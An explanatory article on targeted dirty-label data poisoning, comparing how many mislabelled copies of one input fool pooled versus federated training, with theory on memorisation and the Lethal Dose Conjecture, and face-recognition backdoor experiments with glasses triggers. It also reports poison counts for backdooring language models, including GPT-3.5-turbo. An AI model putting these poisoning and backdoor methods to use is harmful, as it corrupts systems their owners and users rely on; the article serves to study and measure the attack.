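# Dirty-label data poisoning of a chosen input: how many mislabelled copies it takes, in pooled and in federated training

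## The attack and the two ways of training

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it trains on. An image classifier learns from a large collection of labelled pictures, so anyone who can add to the collection can influence what the classifier does later. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds examples whose labels are visibly wrong. For example, an attacker might add several copies of a photograph of a sandal to the training set under the label "sneaker". The owner then trains a network on the set, and the network classifies that photograph as a sneaker while still classifying other sandals, shirts and bags correctly. The number of copies needed depends a good deal on how the training works.

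The sandal and the sneaker come from Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018). *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* uses Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing and footwear in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

Stated formally, the training set D is a list of N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each an input with its label. The attacker picks a target input x, whose true label is y, and a target label t that differs from y. The attacker then adds the pair (x, t) to the list m times:

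D′ = D + m × (x, t)

The network f trains on these N + m examples, and the attack succeeds if f(x) = t. The attacker also wants accuracy on all other inputs to stay the same, so that nobody notices. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so experimenters repeat the training and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

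A poisoned copy can be an exact duplicate of x or a slightly noisy one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, shifted each colour value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, because different cameras would not produce exactly the same pixels. Their attacker knows neither the training set nor the design of the network, and the attack deserves attention in large part because it doesn't require that knowledge.

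### Four attacks it resembles

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's output for any input containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. To plant one in the shoe example, the attacker would paste a small white square into many different pictures, label them all "sneaker", and later paste the same square into any picture they wanted the model to classify as a sneaker. The model would still classify the sandal as a sandal if the picture had no square. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) identify two differences between a backdoor and the poisoning of a single chosen input. A backdoor attacker has to alter the input when the model is in use, and the rule usually affects every input with the trigger instead of just one.

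Sources differ on what counts as a backdoor. Chen and colleagues use the term for both attacks and distinguish them by their "key", which is either a single input or a pattern. They expect a pattern to need more poisoned examples because it has to work on a wider range of inputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "backdoor" only for attacks with a trigger. This narrower sense is safer when discussing how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

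Flipping the labels of a whole class is a blunter attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), the attacker relabels every picture it holds of one class as another, for example airplanes as birds. The equivalent for footwear would be to relabel every sandal the attacker holds as a "sneaker", and the measure of success would be how many sandals in general the network stops recognising. Our one photograph might or might not be misclassified. The term "label flipping" is ambiguous, because NIST uses it both for this wholesale corruption and for inserting a few mislabelled copies of a chosen input.

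Attackers who can't control the labels can use clean-label poisoning. The attacker slightly alters a genuine picture of a sneaker so that a human checker still correctly labels it "sneaker", but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the sandal. When the network learns to classify this picture as a sneaker, it may classify the sandal as one too, because the two representations are close. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed 50 such pictures against a network in which all layers were trainable, and their success rate reached at most 60%.

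Shafahi and colleagues remark in passing that an attacker who controlled the labels would not need their clean-label method. The attacker could add the target once with the wrong label, and the model would overfit to it. NIST describes the same attack with "several" samples instead of one. Both treat the point as obvious and do not measure it. According to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting because the dirty-label version is so easy. Measured counts for the dirty-label attack are therefore rarer than one might expect.

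Finally, some attackers only want to make the model bad. Someone who scatters wrong labels over shoes, shirts and bags alike will lower overall accuracy, and the sandal will be one of many pictures misclassified. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that with label flipping it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples, and that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Those metrics would not reveal an attack on the sandal alone, because even if that photograph were among the 10,000 test pictures, misclassifying it would change measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without doing significantly worse on clean ones.

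### Pooled and federated training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. Given a picture, it returns a probability for each class. The loss on one example is typically −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the class on the label, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch B of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the batch's average loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

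w ← w − η × (average over B of the gradient of the loss)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs.

A poisoned copy enters this calculation like any other example. Suppose the network gives the sandal photograph a 1% chance of being a sneaker. The loss on each poisoned copy is then −ln 0.01, about 4.6, while a correctly labelled picture whose label the network gives a 98% chance has a loss of 0.02. Each batch that contains a copy pushes the weights towards "sneaker" for that photograph, and the push stays strong until the network gives the wrong answer. Correctly labelled pictures of similar sandals push the other way.

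Pooled training uses a single data set gathered in one place. Any batch can mix examples from any contributor, and every step updates the same model. The owner of the data can also inspect the examples directly.

Federated learning removes that possibility on purpose. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data that phone users may not want in a data centre, such as photographs and typed text, which can include passwords. The participants keep their data and send a server only changes to the model. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri use the method. One round of the standard procedure, federated averaging, runs as follows.

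1. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current weights w.
2. Each chosen participant i starts from w and runs gradient descent on its own lᵢ examples, often for several epochs. It ends at weights wᵢ.
3. The participant computes its local update δᵢ = wᵢ − w and sends that to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights:

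w_new = w + Σ αᵢ δᵢ

Here αᵢ is the aggregation weight, participant i's share of the data held by everyone in the round, so the αᵢ add up to 1. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments with ten participants, each holds 6,000 of the 60,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures, so each α is 0.1. Some experimenters simplify by weighting participants equally, as Tolpegin and colleagues do with the five they draw from 50 in each round.

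If every participant in federated averaging takes exactly one step, using all its data as a single batch, the weighted average of their updates equals one pooled step on everybody's data, as McMahan and colleagues show. A poisoned copy would then have the same influence wherever it was held. The two methods differ once participants take many steps on their own before the server averages their updates, which they normally do because uploading is slow compared with local computation.

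A malicious participant can do more than supply bad data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, consider it reasonable to assume that such a participant controls its inputs, its labels and the update it sends, but sees only a small part of the training data. Storing mislabelled sandals and then training honestly is data poisoning, while manipulating the update directly is model poisoning. The simplest form of model poisoning is boosting, which multiplies the malicious update by a factor λ so that it survives the averaging. Setting λ = 1/α, where α is the participant's aggregation weight, exactly cancels that weight. For one of ten equal participants, λ is then 10.

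### Four ways to state the size of an attack

The poison count, m, is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction, m/(N + m), is their share of the training set. The number of times training processes a poisoned example is a separate quantity, which in the simplest case is m times the number of epochs. For federated learning, researchers commonly report the number or percentage of participants the attacker controls.

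The fraction of the training data that is poisoned has long been the standard measure, but Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that it is "not a useful metric for comparisons". They found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the data set even when the fraction is fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted the same backdoor in language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using 250 documents for each. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the small model's training text and 0.00016% of the large one's, a more than twentyfold difference in fraction for the same count.

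How often a poisoned copy is used in training depends on how the program samples the data. In the face-recognition training of Chen and colleagues, some people had far more pictures than others, so the program drew 90 pictures per person in each epoch to balance them. A poisoned copy filed under a person with 180 pictures would be drawn every second epoch on average, and one filed under a person with 900 pictures every tenth, so the same number of copies would be used five times as often in the first case. How the copies are spread across batches may also matter. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned documents into each batch, the attack needed more documents in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave this open.

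Whether an attacker could realistically control a given percentage of participants depends on how many participants there are. In a group of ten hospitals, 10% is one hospital, which an attacker might plausibly control. Many studies of attacks on federated learning assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of participants. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that this would mean 250 million phones.

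Four hypothetical attacks on the sandal show how the rankings can differ. In the two federated cases, 100 participants hold 600 clean pictures each, and all of them train for one epoch in each of 20 rounds.

| Attack | Poison count | Poison fraction | Times seen | Participants controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 60,000 clean pictures, 20 epochs | 5 | 0.008% | 100 | – |
| Pooled, 6 million clean pictures, 3 epochs | 50 | 0.0008% | 150 | – |
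| Federated, all copies with one participant | 200 | 0.33% | 4,000 | 1 of 100 |
| Federated, two copies with each of ten participants | 20 | 0.03% | 400 | 10 of 100 |

The size of an attack depends on how it is measured. Fifty mislabelled copies among six million pictures are ten times as many as five among 60,000, but they make up a tenfold smaller fraction of the data. In federated training, an attack can also be measured by its participants' weight in the server's average. Ten participants with 20 copies between them carry about a tenth of that weight, while a single participant with 200 copies carries little more than a hundredth. Experiments have to show which measure best predicts success, and the answer may differ between pooled and federated training.

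Chen and colleagues used pooled training, and their attack worked every time with five mislabelled near-copies of one face among about 600,000 images. Bhagoji and colleagues used federated training and gave one of ten participants 1,000 mislabelled copies of one sandal image, but the attack never worked.

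## What theory says about the number of copies

The number of copies an attack needs depends on how the learner turns examples into predictions. The number is easiest to work out by hand for k nearest neighbours, which has no weights to train. To classify a picture, it finds the k most similar pictures in the training set and predicts their most common label.

### Nearest neighbours

Suppose k = 5 and the target is a sandal photograph whose five nearest neighbours are all correctly labelled sandals. Each poisoned copy is identical to the target, so it takes one of the five places and pushes out the least similar neighbour. The attacker therefore needs three copies to win the vote 3 to 2. One or two correctly labelled copies of the photograph in the training set would not change this, because the three poisoned copies would still hold most of the places. With three or more correct copies,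 there are more exact matches than places, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties in distance.

An attacker may need fewer copies if the target already has some neighbours from the other class. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that an attacker who replaces examples must replace half as many as the margin, rounded up. The margin is the number of neighbours with the true label minus the number with the most common wrong label. Each replacement can lower it by two, by removing a vote for the true label and adding one for the wrong label. Five sandals give a margin of 5, so the attacker needs three replacements. Four sandals and a sneaker give a margin of 3, so two are enough.

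Gao and colleagues applied the rule to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training pictures. The average number of changes an attacker needed grew almost linearly with k. With a large k, the classifier kept an accuracy of around 80% even when the attacker could change 100 training examples for each digit it targeted. A large k also slightly lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

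This rule does not include the size of the training set. If k stays at 5, three copies are enough among 60,000 pictures or 6 million, because extra clean pictures only fill the other two places with closer matches. If the owner sets k to a fixed share of the training set, the number of copies needed rises in proportion to the data. So even this simple learner can require either a constant number of poisoned copies or a constant fraction, depending on how k is set.

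### A model that memorises

A large neural network can fit one photograph almost separately from everything else it has learned. Suppose the training set contains c correct copies of the target and m wrong ones, and that no other example affects the network's answer for it. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the true label. It does best to put all the remaining probability on the target label, so the total loss on these copies is

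L(p) = −c ln p − m ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −c/p + m/(1 − p). It is zero when c(1 − p) = mp, which gives

p = c/(c + m)

Since L curves upwards everywhere, this is its minimum. The network ends up reproducing the frequencies of the labels it has seen for that input. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, defines memorising noisy labels this way. If two of an input's three labels agree, the model outputs that label with probability 2/3. Liu admits that this is a simplification and conjectures that, for the main results, it is enough for the model to rank the labels by frequency. The attack also needs only this ranking.

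The network therefore gives the wrong answer when m is greater than c. An attacker needs two wrong copies if the training set contains one correct copy, and 21 for a product photograph that a shop has uploaded twenty times. If there is no correct copy, c is zero and the loss is −m ln(1 − p), which keeps falling until p reaches zero, whatever the value of m, so a single wrong copy can suffice. Shafahi and colleagues' passing remark about adding the target once with the wrong label rests on the same reasoning. These counts assume that all the wrong copies carry the same label. Four copies with four different wrong labels would produce a five-way tie with a single correct one.

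An attacker who can relabel existing examples needs about half as many changes, because each change removes a correct copy and adds a wrong one. To outnumber six correct copies, the attacker has to add seven wrong ones or relabel four.

The same balance between c and m underlies a classic limit on learning from corrupted data, which Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents in a simplified form. Suppose the sandal photograph makes up a share s of the clean data, and the attacker gets to replace each example with probability r. The attacker always substitutes the sandal with the wrong label. Correct copies then make up a share (1 − r)s of what the learner receives, and wrong copies make up r. The two are equal when

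r = s/(1 + s)

When there are as many mislabelled copies as correct ones, no learner can tell which label is right, however much data it gets. If the photograph makes up 1% of the clean data, the attacker needs to control about 0.99% of the examples, or 594 out of 60,000. The fraction matters here only because the photograph occurs at a fixed rate. If the photograph occurs just once (c = 1), two mislabelled copies outnumber it however large the rest of the data set grows.

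The derivation describes a network that has finished learning, but real training stops earlier. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1 to 99 for "sneaker", and each pass over a poisoned copy multiplies those odds by 1.1. This factor is invented, and the example ignores anything that would lower the odds. Reaching even odds takes 49 passes. In 20 epochs, one copy supplies 20 passes, two supply 40 and three supply 60, so the attack would need three copies, even though one would be enough with unlimited training.

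A higher learning rate makes each training pass change the model more. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, they needed 90 poisoned samples for a success rate above 80% at the lowest learning rate they tried, and only 20 at a learning rate 16 times higher. The number of samples fell by a factor of only 4.5, so it is not inversely proportional to the learning rate.

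Random variation in training also blurs the threshold. In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), the attacker wants to know whether somebody's private example is in the training set. Against k nearest neighbours with k = 5, the attacker adds two correctly labelled copies of the example, two mislabelled copies and a mislabelled near-copy. If the example is already in the set, the five exact matches vote 3 to 2 for the true label. If it isn't, the near-copy becomes the fifth neighbour and the vote is 3 to 2 for the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues consider such a sharp switch unlikely in deep networks because training is random, although they found that confidence in the true label fell as they added up to 16 mislabelled copies.

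### A model that also generalises

Networks do more than memorise, so the copies also have to outweigh the correctly labelled pictures of similar sandals. One way to picture this is to give each clean neighbour a weight between 0 and 1, which says how strongly training on that neighbour affects the answer for the target, compared with training on the target itself. The attack succeeds when

m > c + (sum of the neighbours' weights)

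In a hypothetical example, suppose the target has no correctly labelled copies and 200 clean neighbours with an average weight of 0.02. Together, the neighbours count as much as four correct copies, so the attacker needs five mislabelled copies. If the owner doubles the data and the target has 400 such neighbours, they count as much as eight correct copies, and the attacker needs nine mislabelled ones.

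However, a model trained on more data may also learn to distinguish this sandal from others that it used to treat as nearly the same. If the average weight halves to 0.01, the 400 neighbours count as four again, and five copies still suffice.

| Clean neighbours | Average weight | Neighbours count as | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 9 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
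| 20,000 | 0.02 | 400 | 401 |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 40 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 0.0002 | 4 | 5 |

The last three rows all have a hundred times the original data. The number of copies needed stays constant if the average weight falls as fast as the number of neighbours rises. If the weight doesn't fall at all, the number of copies grows almost in proportion to the data, so they remain a roughly constant fraction of it. If the weight falls more slowly than the number of neighbours rises, the number of copies grows but the fraction shrinks. The arithmetic alone can't determine which row describes a real network. The near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found in language models fit the last row, but they planted backdoors, and a trigger may have few clean neighbours anyway.

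There is some evidence that neighbouring training examples have less influence on the predictions of accurate, flexible models. Gao and colleagues added copies of each MNIST test digit under the label that the classifier ranked second. Neural networks were more accurate than k nearest neighbours with a large k before the attack, but less accurate under it. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to change their prediction for one input. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, both commonly used to discourage overfitting, did not help against the attack.

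A linear classifier is far less flexible. It separates two classes with a flat boundary, so it can't make an exception for one photograph, and an attacker has to move the whole boundary past the target. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few existing labels an attacker would have to change to do this. They prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead. For one handwritten 0, changing the labels of two training digits out of thousands was enough to allow the answer 4. This means only that some linear classifier fits the changed labels and gives the wrong answer, and ordinary training might produce a different one.

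Clean data can even help an attacker, at least when the attack uses a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) presents a regression model in which adding related clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones strengthens the learned effect. A plausible reason is that the clean examples show the model how to behave when the trigger is absent, so that it attributes the unusual behaviour to the trigger. The strength of the effect can never exceed

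1/(1 + κ/m)

where m is the number of poisoned examples and κ is a constant. If κ were 100, for instance, 50 poisoned examples could never bring the strength above one third, while 400 could bring it up to 0.8. So there is a minimum count, and no amount of clean data makes up for falling short of it.

The regression model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It has no batches, but in the accompanying experiments the smallest number of poisoned examples that worked was about one per batch. With 500 poisoned examples, the measured effect also fell as clean data increased. The model predicts no trigger effect if the trigger is missing from every example, so it doesn't apply to copies of a single photograph, whose clean neighbours mostly make the attack harder.

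### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These calculations take the learner as given, but other theorists ask how much poisoning the best possible learner could withstand. Gao and colleagues showed that learning remains possible if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the data set grows, and that for some problems a constant share can make it impossible. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a more exact threshold. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict the target correctly, no defence on a training set of size N can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned samples.

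"Order" means that the conjecture ignores constant factors. For a training set of 60,000, the limit is about 100 poisoned samples if 600 clean pictures are enough to recognise the sandal, and about 1,000 if 60 are enough. Inputs that a learner can get right from little data are therefore easier to protect.

The formal version fixes an input x and its most likely label y, and defines n as the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts y with probability at least τ. The conjecture is that for every learner, some attack lowers the probability of y to that of a random guess using, on average, at most order N/n insertions or removals. The formal version excludes learners that ignore the data, such as one that always predicts "sandal", because poisoning cannot affect them.

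The intuition behind the conjecture is that if N/n of the samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain one of them on average. A learner that needs n samples to learn the task is therefore not guaranteed a clean set.

Wang and colleagues prove the relation for three kinds of task.

- In the easiest, the inputs already fall into k perfect clusters, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes order k clean samples, and poisoning order 1/k of the data defeats every learner.
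- In the hardest, there are M inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs order M clean samples, and the attacker needs order 1/M of the data.
- In the third, each of k classes forms a round Gaussian cloud around its own centre. The learner needs order k/Δ samples and the attacker order Δ/k of the data, where Δ measures how much closer the target is to its own class's centre than to the next one. A target almost midway between two centres has a small Δ, so it is hard to learn and easy to poison.

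The c-against-m calculation also applies to the memorising task. With 60,000 examples spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, each input occurs about six times, which matches N/M. An attacker can cancel the correct copies of the target by adding about six mislabelled ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. It compares two possible data distributions, U and V, under which the target has different correct labels. The total variation distance between them, δ, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Telling U from V takes at least order 1/δ samples, and an attacker can make N samples from U look exactly like samples from V by changing δN of them on average. If the task needs n samples and n is about 1/δ, the attacker changes about N/n samples. A full proof would have to show that every task that needs n samples has such a close alternative distribution,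 and the general statement remains a conjecture.

Its attacker can remove clean examples as well as add mislabelled copies, so the limit might be higher against an attacker who can only add copies. The difference is probably small where only copies of the target matter, because adding a mislabelled copy has as much effect as removing a correctly labelled one.

A limit of N/n and the idea that five copies can fool a network of any size can both be true. The conjectured limit is an upper bound on what the best defence could tolerate, and an ordinary network may tolerate far less. With n = 600, the limit is about 100 poisoned samples for a training set of 60,000 and about 10,000 for one of 6 million. A network that memorises everything, with no correct copy of the target in its training set, fails after one wrong copy at either size. If a defender instead split the 60,000 pictures into 100 parts,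 trained a separate model on each and let the models vote, five copies would spoil at most five votes. A small constant count against undefended networks therefore mainly shows how far they are from the limit.

Since n is specific to each input, the number of poisoned samples needed should vary between targets. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, and they do not expect these digits to be equally vulnerable. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds wide variation even within one class. Gradient matching, a clean-label attack, was generally effective on 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, but its success rate differed substantially from one picture to another. A count measured on a single target may therefore be a poor guide to the count for another.

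Other results concern the share of inputs that an attacker can make the learner mislabel. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who knows which randomly drawn input the learner will face and can replace a fraction ε of the training set. If some function in the learner's family labels every input correctly, the lowest error the learner can guarantee is of order dε, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, if ε is 0.01%, the attacker can change six of 60,000 examples, which is enough to change the learner's label for an input that occurs only a few times. A family with d = 100 may have about 100 such rare inputs, and if each makes up 0.01% of the data, together they make up 1%, or dε.

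Real labels are often ambiguous, which makes the attack easier. If people have labelled the same shoe "sandal" 303 times and "sneaker" 297 times, changing six labels reverses the majority. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no function in the family is perfect, the unavoidable extra error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. In the example this is 10% instead of 1%, again ignoring constants. Even to guarantee this, the learner must randomise its choice of function, because an attacker can too easily change a deterministic learner's prediction when the evidence is close.

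### Loss of general quality

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that averaging the Lethal Dose Conjecture's limit over all inputs overestimates the power of an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. A targeted attacker can use every poisoned example against one input, whereas an attacker who wants errors everywhere has to use the same examples against all of them.

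For this kind of damage, theory does point to the poison fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum, the harm generally grows with the square of the fraction. A model with a single weight w shows why. Let the loss on clean data be w²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the loss on poisoned data be (w − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1. Training on a mixture with a poison fraction ε minimises

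(1 − ε)w²/2 + ε(w − 1)²/2

The minimum is at w = ε, where the loss on clean data has risen from 0 to ε²/2, so doubling the poison fraction quadruples the increase. The weight moves in proportion to the poison fraction, but the clean loss is flat near its minimum, so a small move raises it very little.

Halder and colleagues did not find this square law when they trained language models on partly corrupted text. The damage followed a non-integer power of the poison fraction, and the exponent changed with model size and training length. They explain such exponents with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Cutting off extreme values would limit the poison's influence but also discard some of that signal, and the best compromise depends on the amount of poison.

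In Halder and colleagues' solvable model, a number q describes the tail, and a smaller q means more extreme values. If the number of samples grows in step with the number of weights, the damage grows as the poison fraction ε to the power q/(q + 2). If samples are far more plentiful than weights, the power is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, the powers are 2/3 and 1.5, so doubling the poison fraction multiplies the damage by about 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Halder and colleagues state that they measure general quality, not the success of a targeted attack.

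Under the square law, the general damage from five mislabelled copies among 60,000 pictures is proportional to a number below one in a hundred million. With 6 million pictures, that number would be ten thousand times smaller. But the chance of misclassifying the sandal may not fall, because it depends on how the five copies compare with the correctly labelled copies and close neighbours of the sandal photograph.

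## Face-recognition experiments: five near-copies or about fifty patterned images

The best-known counts come from face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues. They imagined a company whose doors open when a camera recognises an employee. An insider or intruder adds a few pictures to the training set, labelled with the name of an employee who has access to most rooms, and the system later mistakes the attacker for that employee.

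### Data and networks

The experiments used YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, which left 1,283 people and around 600,000 images, or about 470 per person. They split the images into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, so the simulated attacker never used the clean training data. The test set had ten images per person.

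Chen and colleagues attacked two networks, DeepID and VGG-Face. They trained all nine layers of DeepID from scratch for 450 epochs, after which it recognised 97.83% of clean test images. VGG-Face has 38 layers and had already been trained by its developers on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer for 50 epochs, after which it recognised 99.56%. This imitates an owner who has a large stock of clean data, because the poisoned images can affect only the last layer.

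A prediction counted only if the network assigned it a probability above 0.85. Anything lower counted as "not sure", as it might in a real security system. The attacker therefore had to push the wrong name's probability above 0.85, which is harder than just making it the most likely name.

### Five near-copies of one photograph

In each run, Chen and colleagues picked a face image and a wrong person's name at random. They added five copies of the image, each with different slight pixel noise, to the training set under that name and trained DeepID in the usual way. Then they tested the network on the original image and on 20 noisy copies it had not trained on.

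In all ten runs, the network gave the wrong name for every test image, with a confidence of almost 1. Accuracy on clean test images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, so the owner would have noticed nothing unusual. Other face images did not set off the attack.

Ten successes out of ten do not prove that the attack always works, because an attack that worked only 74% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about one series out of twenty. But Chen and colleagues also tried it with 50 photographs they had taken themselves of five friends in sunglasses or reading glasses, from five angles. Five poisoned copies were enough for every photograph.

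The friends were presumably not among the 1,283 people in the collection, so the training set held no correctly labelled pictures of them. The attacks on faces from the collection are a harder test. The collection has only about two videos per person, so many of a person's 470 or so frames must look nearly the same as the target image. Those frames all carry the correct name, yet five mislabelled copies were enough for the attack to succeed.

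The high confidence also suggests that the similar frames had little effect. In the simple model of a network that memorises, five wrong copies and one correct one give a confidence of 5/6, or 83%, in the wrong name, which would have counted as "not sure". So the target image itself was probably not in the training set under its true name. If "almost 1" means 99%, all the similar frames together counted for only about a twentieth of one copy. The model is crude, but the result fits a flexible network that treats one image almost separately from similar ones.

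The attack on VGG-Face also succeeded every time with five copies, which is more surprising because the retrained last layer is only a linear classifier. But that layer works on the many features that the earlier layers compute, and with enough features a flat boundary can separate a single image from the rest. In an extreme case, Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of another network, with 2,048 weights, on 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish. With more weights than pictures, the layer was certain to fit every training picture, and one clean-label poison was enough for each of the 1,099 targets they tried. VGG-Face had far more training images, so that guarantee doesn't apply, but its last layer still fitted 99.93% of them.

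Chen and colleagues tried only five copies for a single image. Five were enough in these conditions, but one or two might also have been. The noise they added was slight, at most 2% of the brightness range. They did not test whether a network poisoned with one photograph would also misidentify the same person in a new pose or under different light. An attacker who can't show the camera that particular photograph may need a broader method.

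### Patterns that work on any face

A pattern attack, or backdoor with a trigger, is broader because it works on any face that carries the pattern. Chen and colleagues used a pair of black-framed glasses, a pair of purple sunglasses, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. They pasted the glasses onto the face, or blended a pattern into the picture:

blended image = a × pattern + (1 − a) × face

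The blend ratio a sets how visible the pattern is. An attacker may want a faint pattern in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a stronger one when using the system. Glasses make this easy, because the attacker can blend them faintly into the training images and later wear a real pair.

The table gives some of the results for DeepID. The blend ratios are percentages, and at 100% the glasses are opaque.

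| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Blend ratio in use | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium glasses, either pair | 100% | 100% | 57 | around 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 20% | 100% | 57 | above 90% |
| Large black frames | 20% | 100% | 57 | 7.25% |
| Medium black frames | 20% | 100% | 115 | 22.13% |
| Random noise | 20% | 50% | 115 | 97.43% |
| Random noise | 10% | 10% | 1,154 | 44.90% |
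| Hello Kitty | 2% | 20% | 115 | 83.00% |
| Hello Kitty | 2% | 20% | 230 | 91.79% |

The figure of "around 50" comes from the successful attacks with 57 images, but the same number almost completely failed with large black frames. When the glasses were faint in training, the black frames needed about ten times as many images as the sunglasses for the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network connects the sunglasses with the target's name more easily because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair of glasses in this test worked more than 90% of the time.

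The counts of 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 images that DeepID's training drew per epoch, rounded down. Therefore, 57 is the lowest of a set of counts that the experimenters chose in advance. They did not search for the smallest number that works, and some patterns might need fewer.

In VGG-Face, random noise succeeded 99.86% of the time with only 11 poisoned images, while Hello Kitty needed about a hundred times as many (1,154) to reach 92.70%. This is possibly because faces overlaid with noise produce features unlike those of any ordinary face, so the last layer can easily separate them. Sunglasses were harder to plant in VGG-Face than in DeepID. When they were faint in training, 577 images gave a success rate of 85.44% and 1,154 gave 95.12%.

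Real glasses gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues tested DeepID on five photographs of each of the five friends, each time after poisoning the training set with 20 photographs of the other four wearing the glasses and up to 180 digitally edited images. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded on all five photographs of each of two friends with 40 poisoned images. For the other three friends, even 200 were not enough to succeed on all five.

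Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the sunglasses attack in *Fine-Pruning*. They trained DeepID on images from the same collection Chen and colleagues used, with the same number of people and 90 images of each. They put the sunglasses on the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and changed the labels to the target's name. The attack worked every time, and accuracy on clean images was 97.8%. This confirms that the attack works, but 180 people is more than three times the number of images in Chen and colleagues' smallest test. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) also follows Chen and colleagues' blending method and uses 500 poisoned images for a single trigger. Neither experiment tests whether fifty images are enough or repeats the attack with five near-copies.

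### Why one photograph needs fewer examples

When the target is a single photograph, the network has to learn the wrong label for only a narrow range of inputs. The five training copies and the 20 test versions differ only in random noise of the same kind, so a network that has memorised the copies will almost inevitably mislabel the test versions too.

A pattern attack works only if the feature that the poisoned pictures share is easier for the network to learn than the individual pictures are to memorise. Suppose the attacker adds 57 pictures of different people in sunglasses, all labelled with the target's name. The network could memorise each picture as a separate exception without learning anything about sunglasses. It would then still recognise anyone else who put them on.

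The network also has to apply that rule to people it has never seen with the pattern. Even if each of the 57 pictures shows a different person, they cover only 4.4% of the 1,283 people in the collection. For everyone else, the sunglasses have to outweigh the facial features the network has learned to associate with the correct name. A conspicuous pattern makes this easier, which fits the finding that sunglasses worked better than thin black frames.

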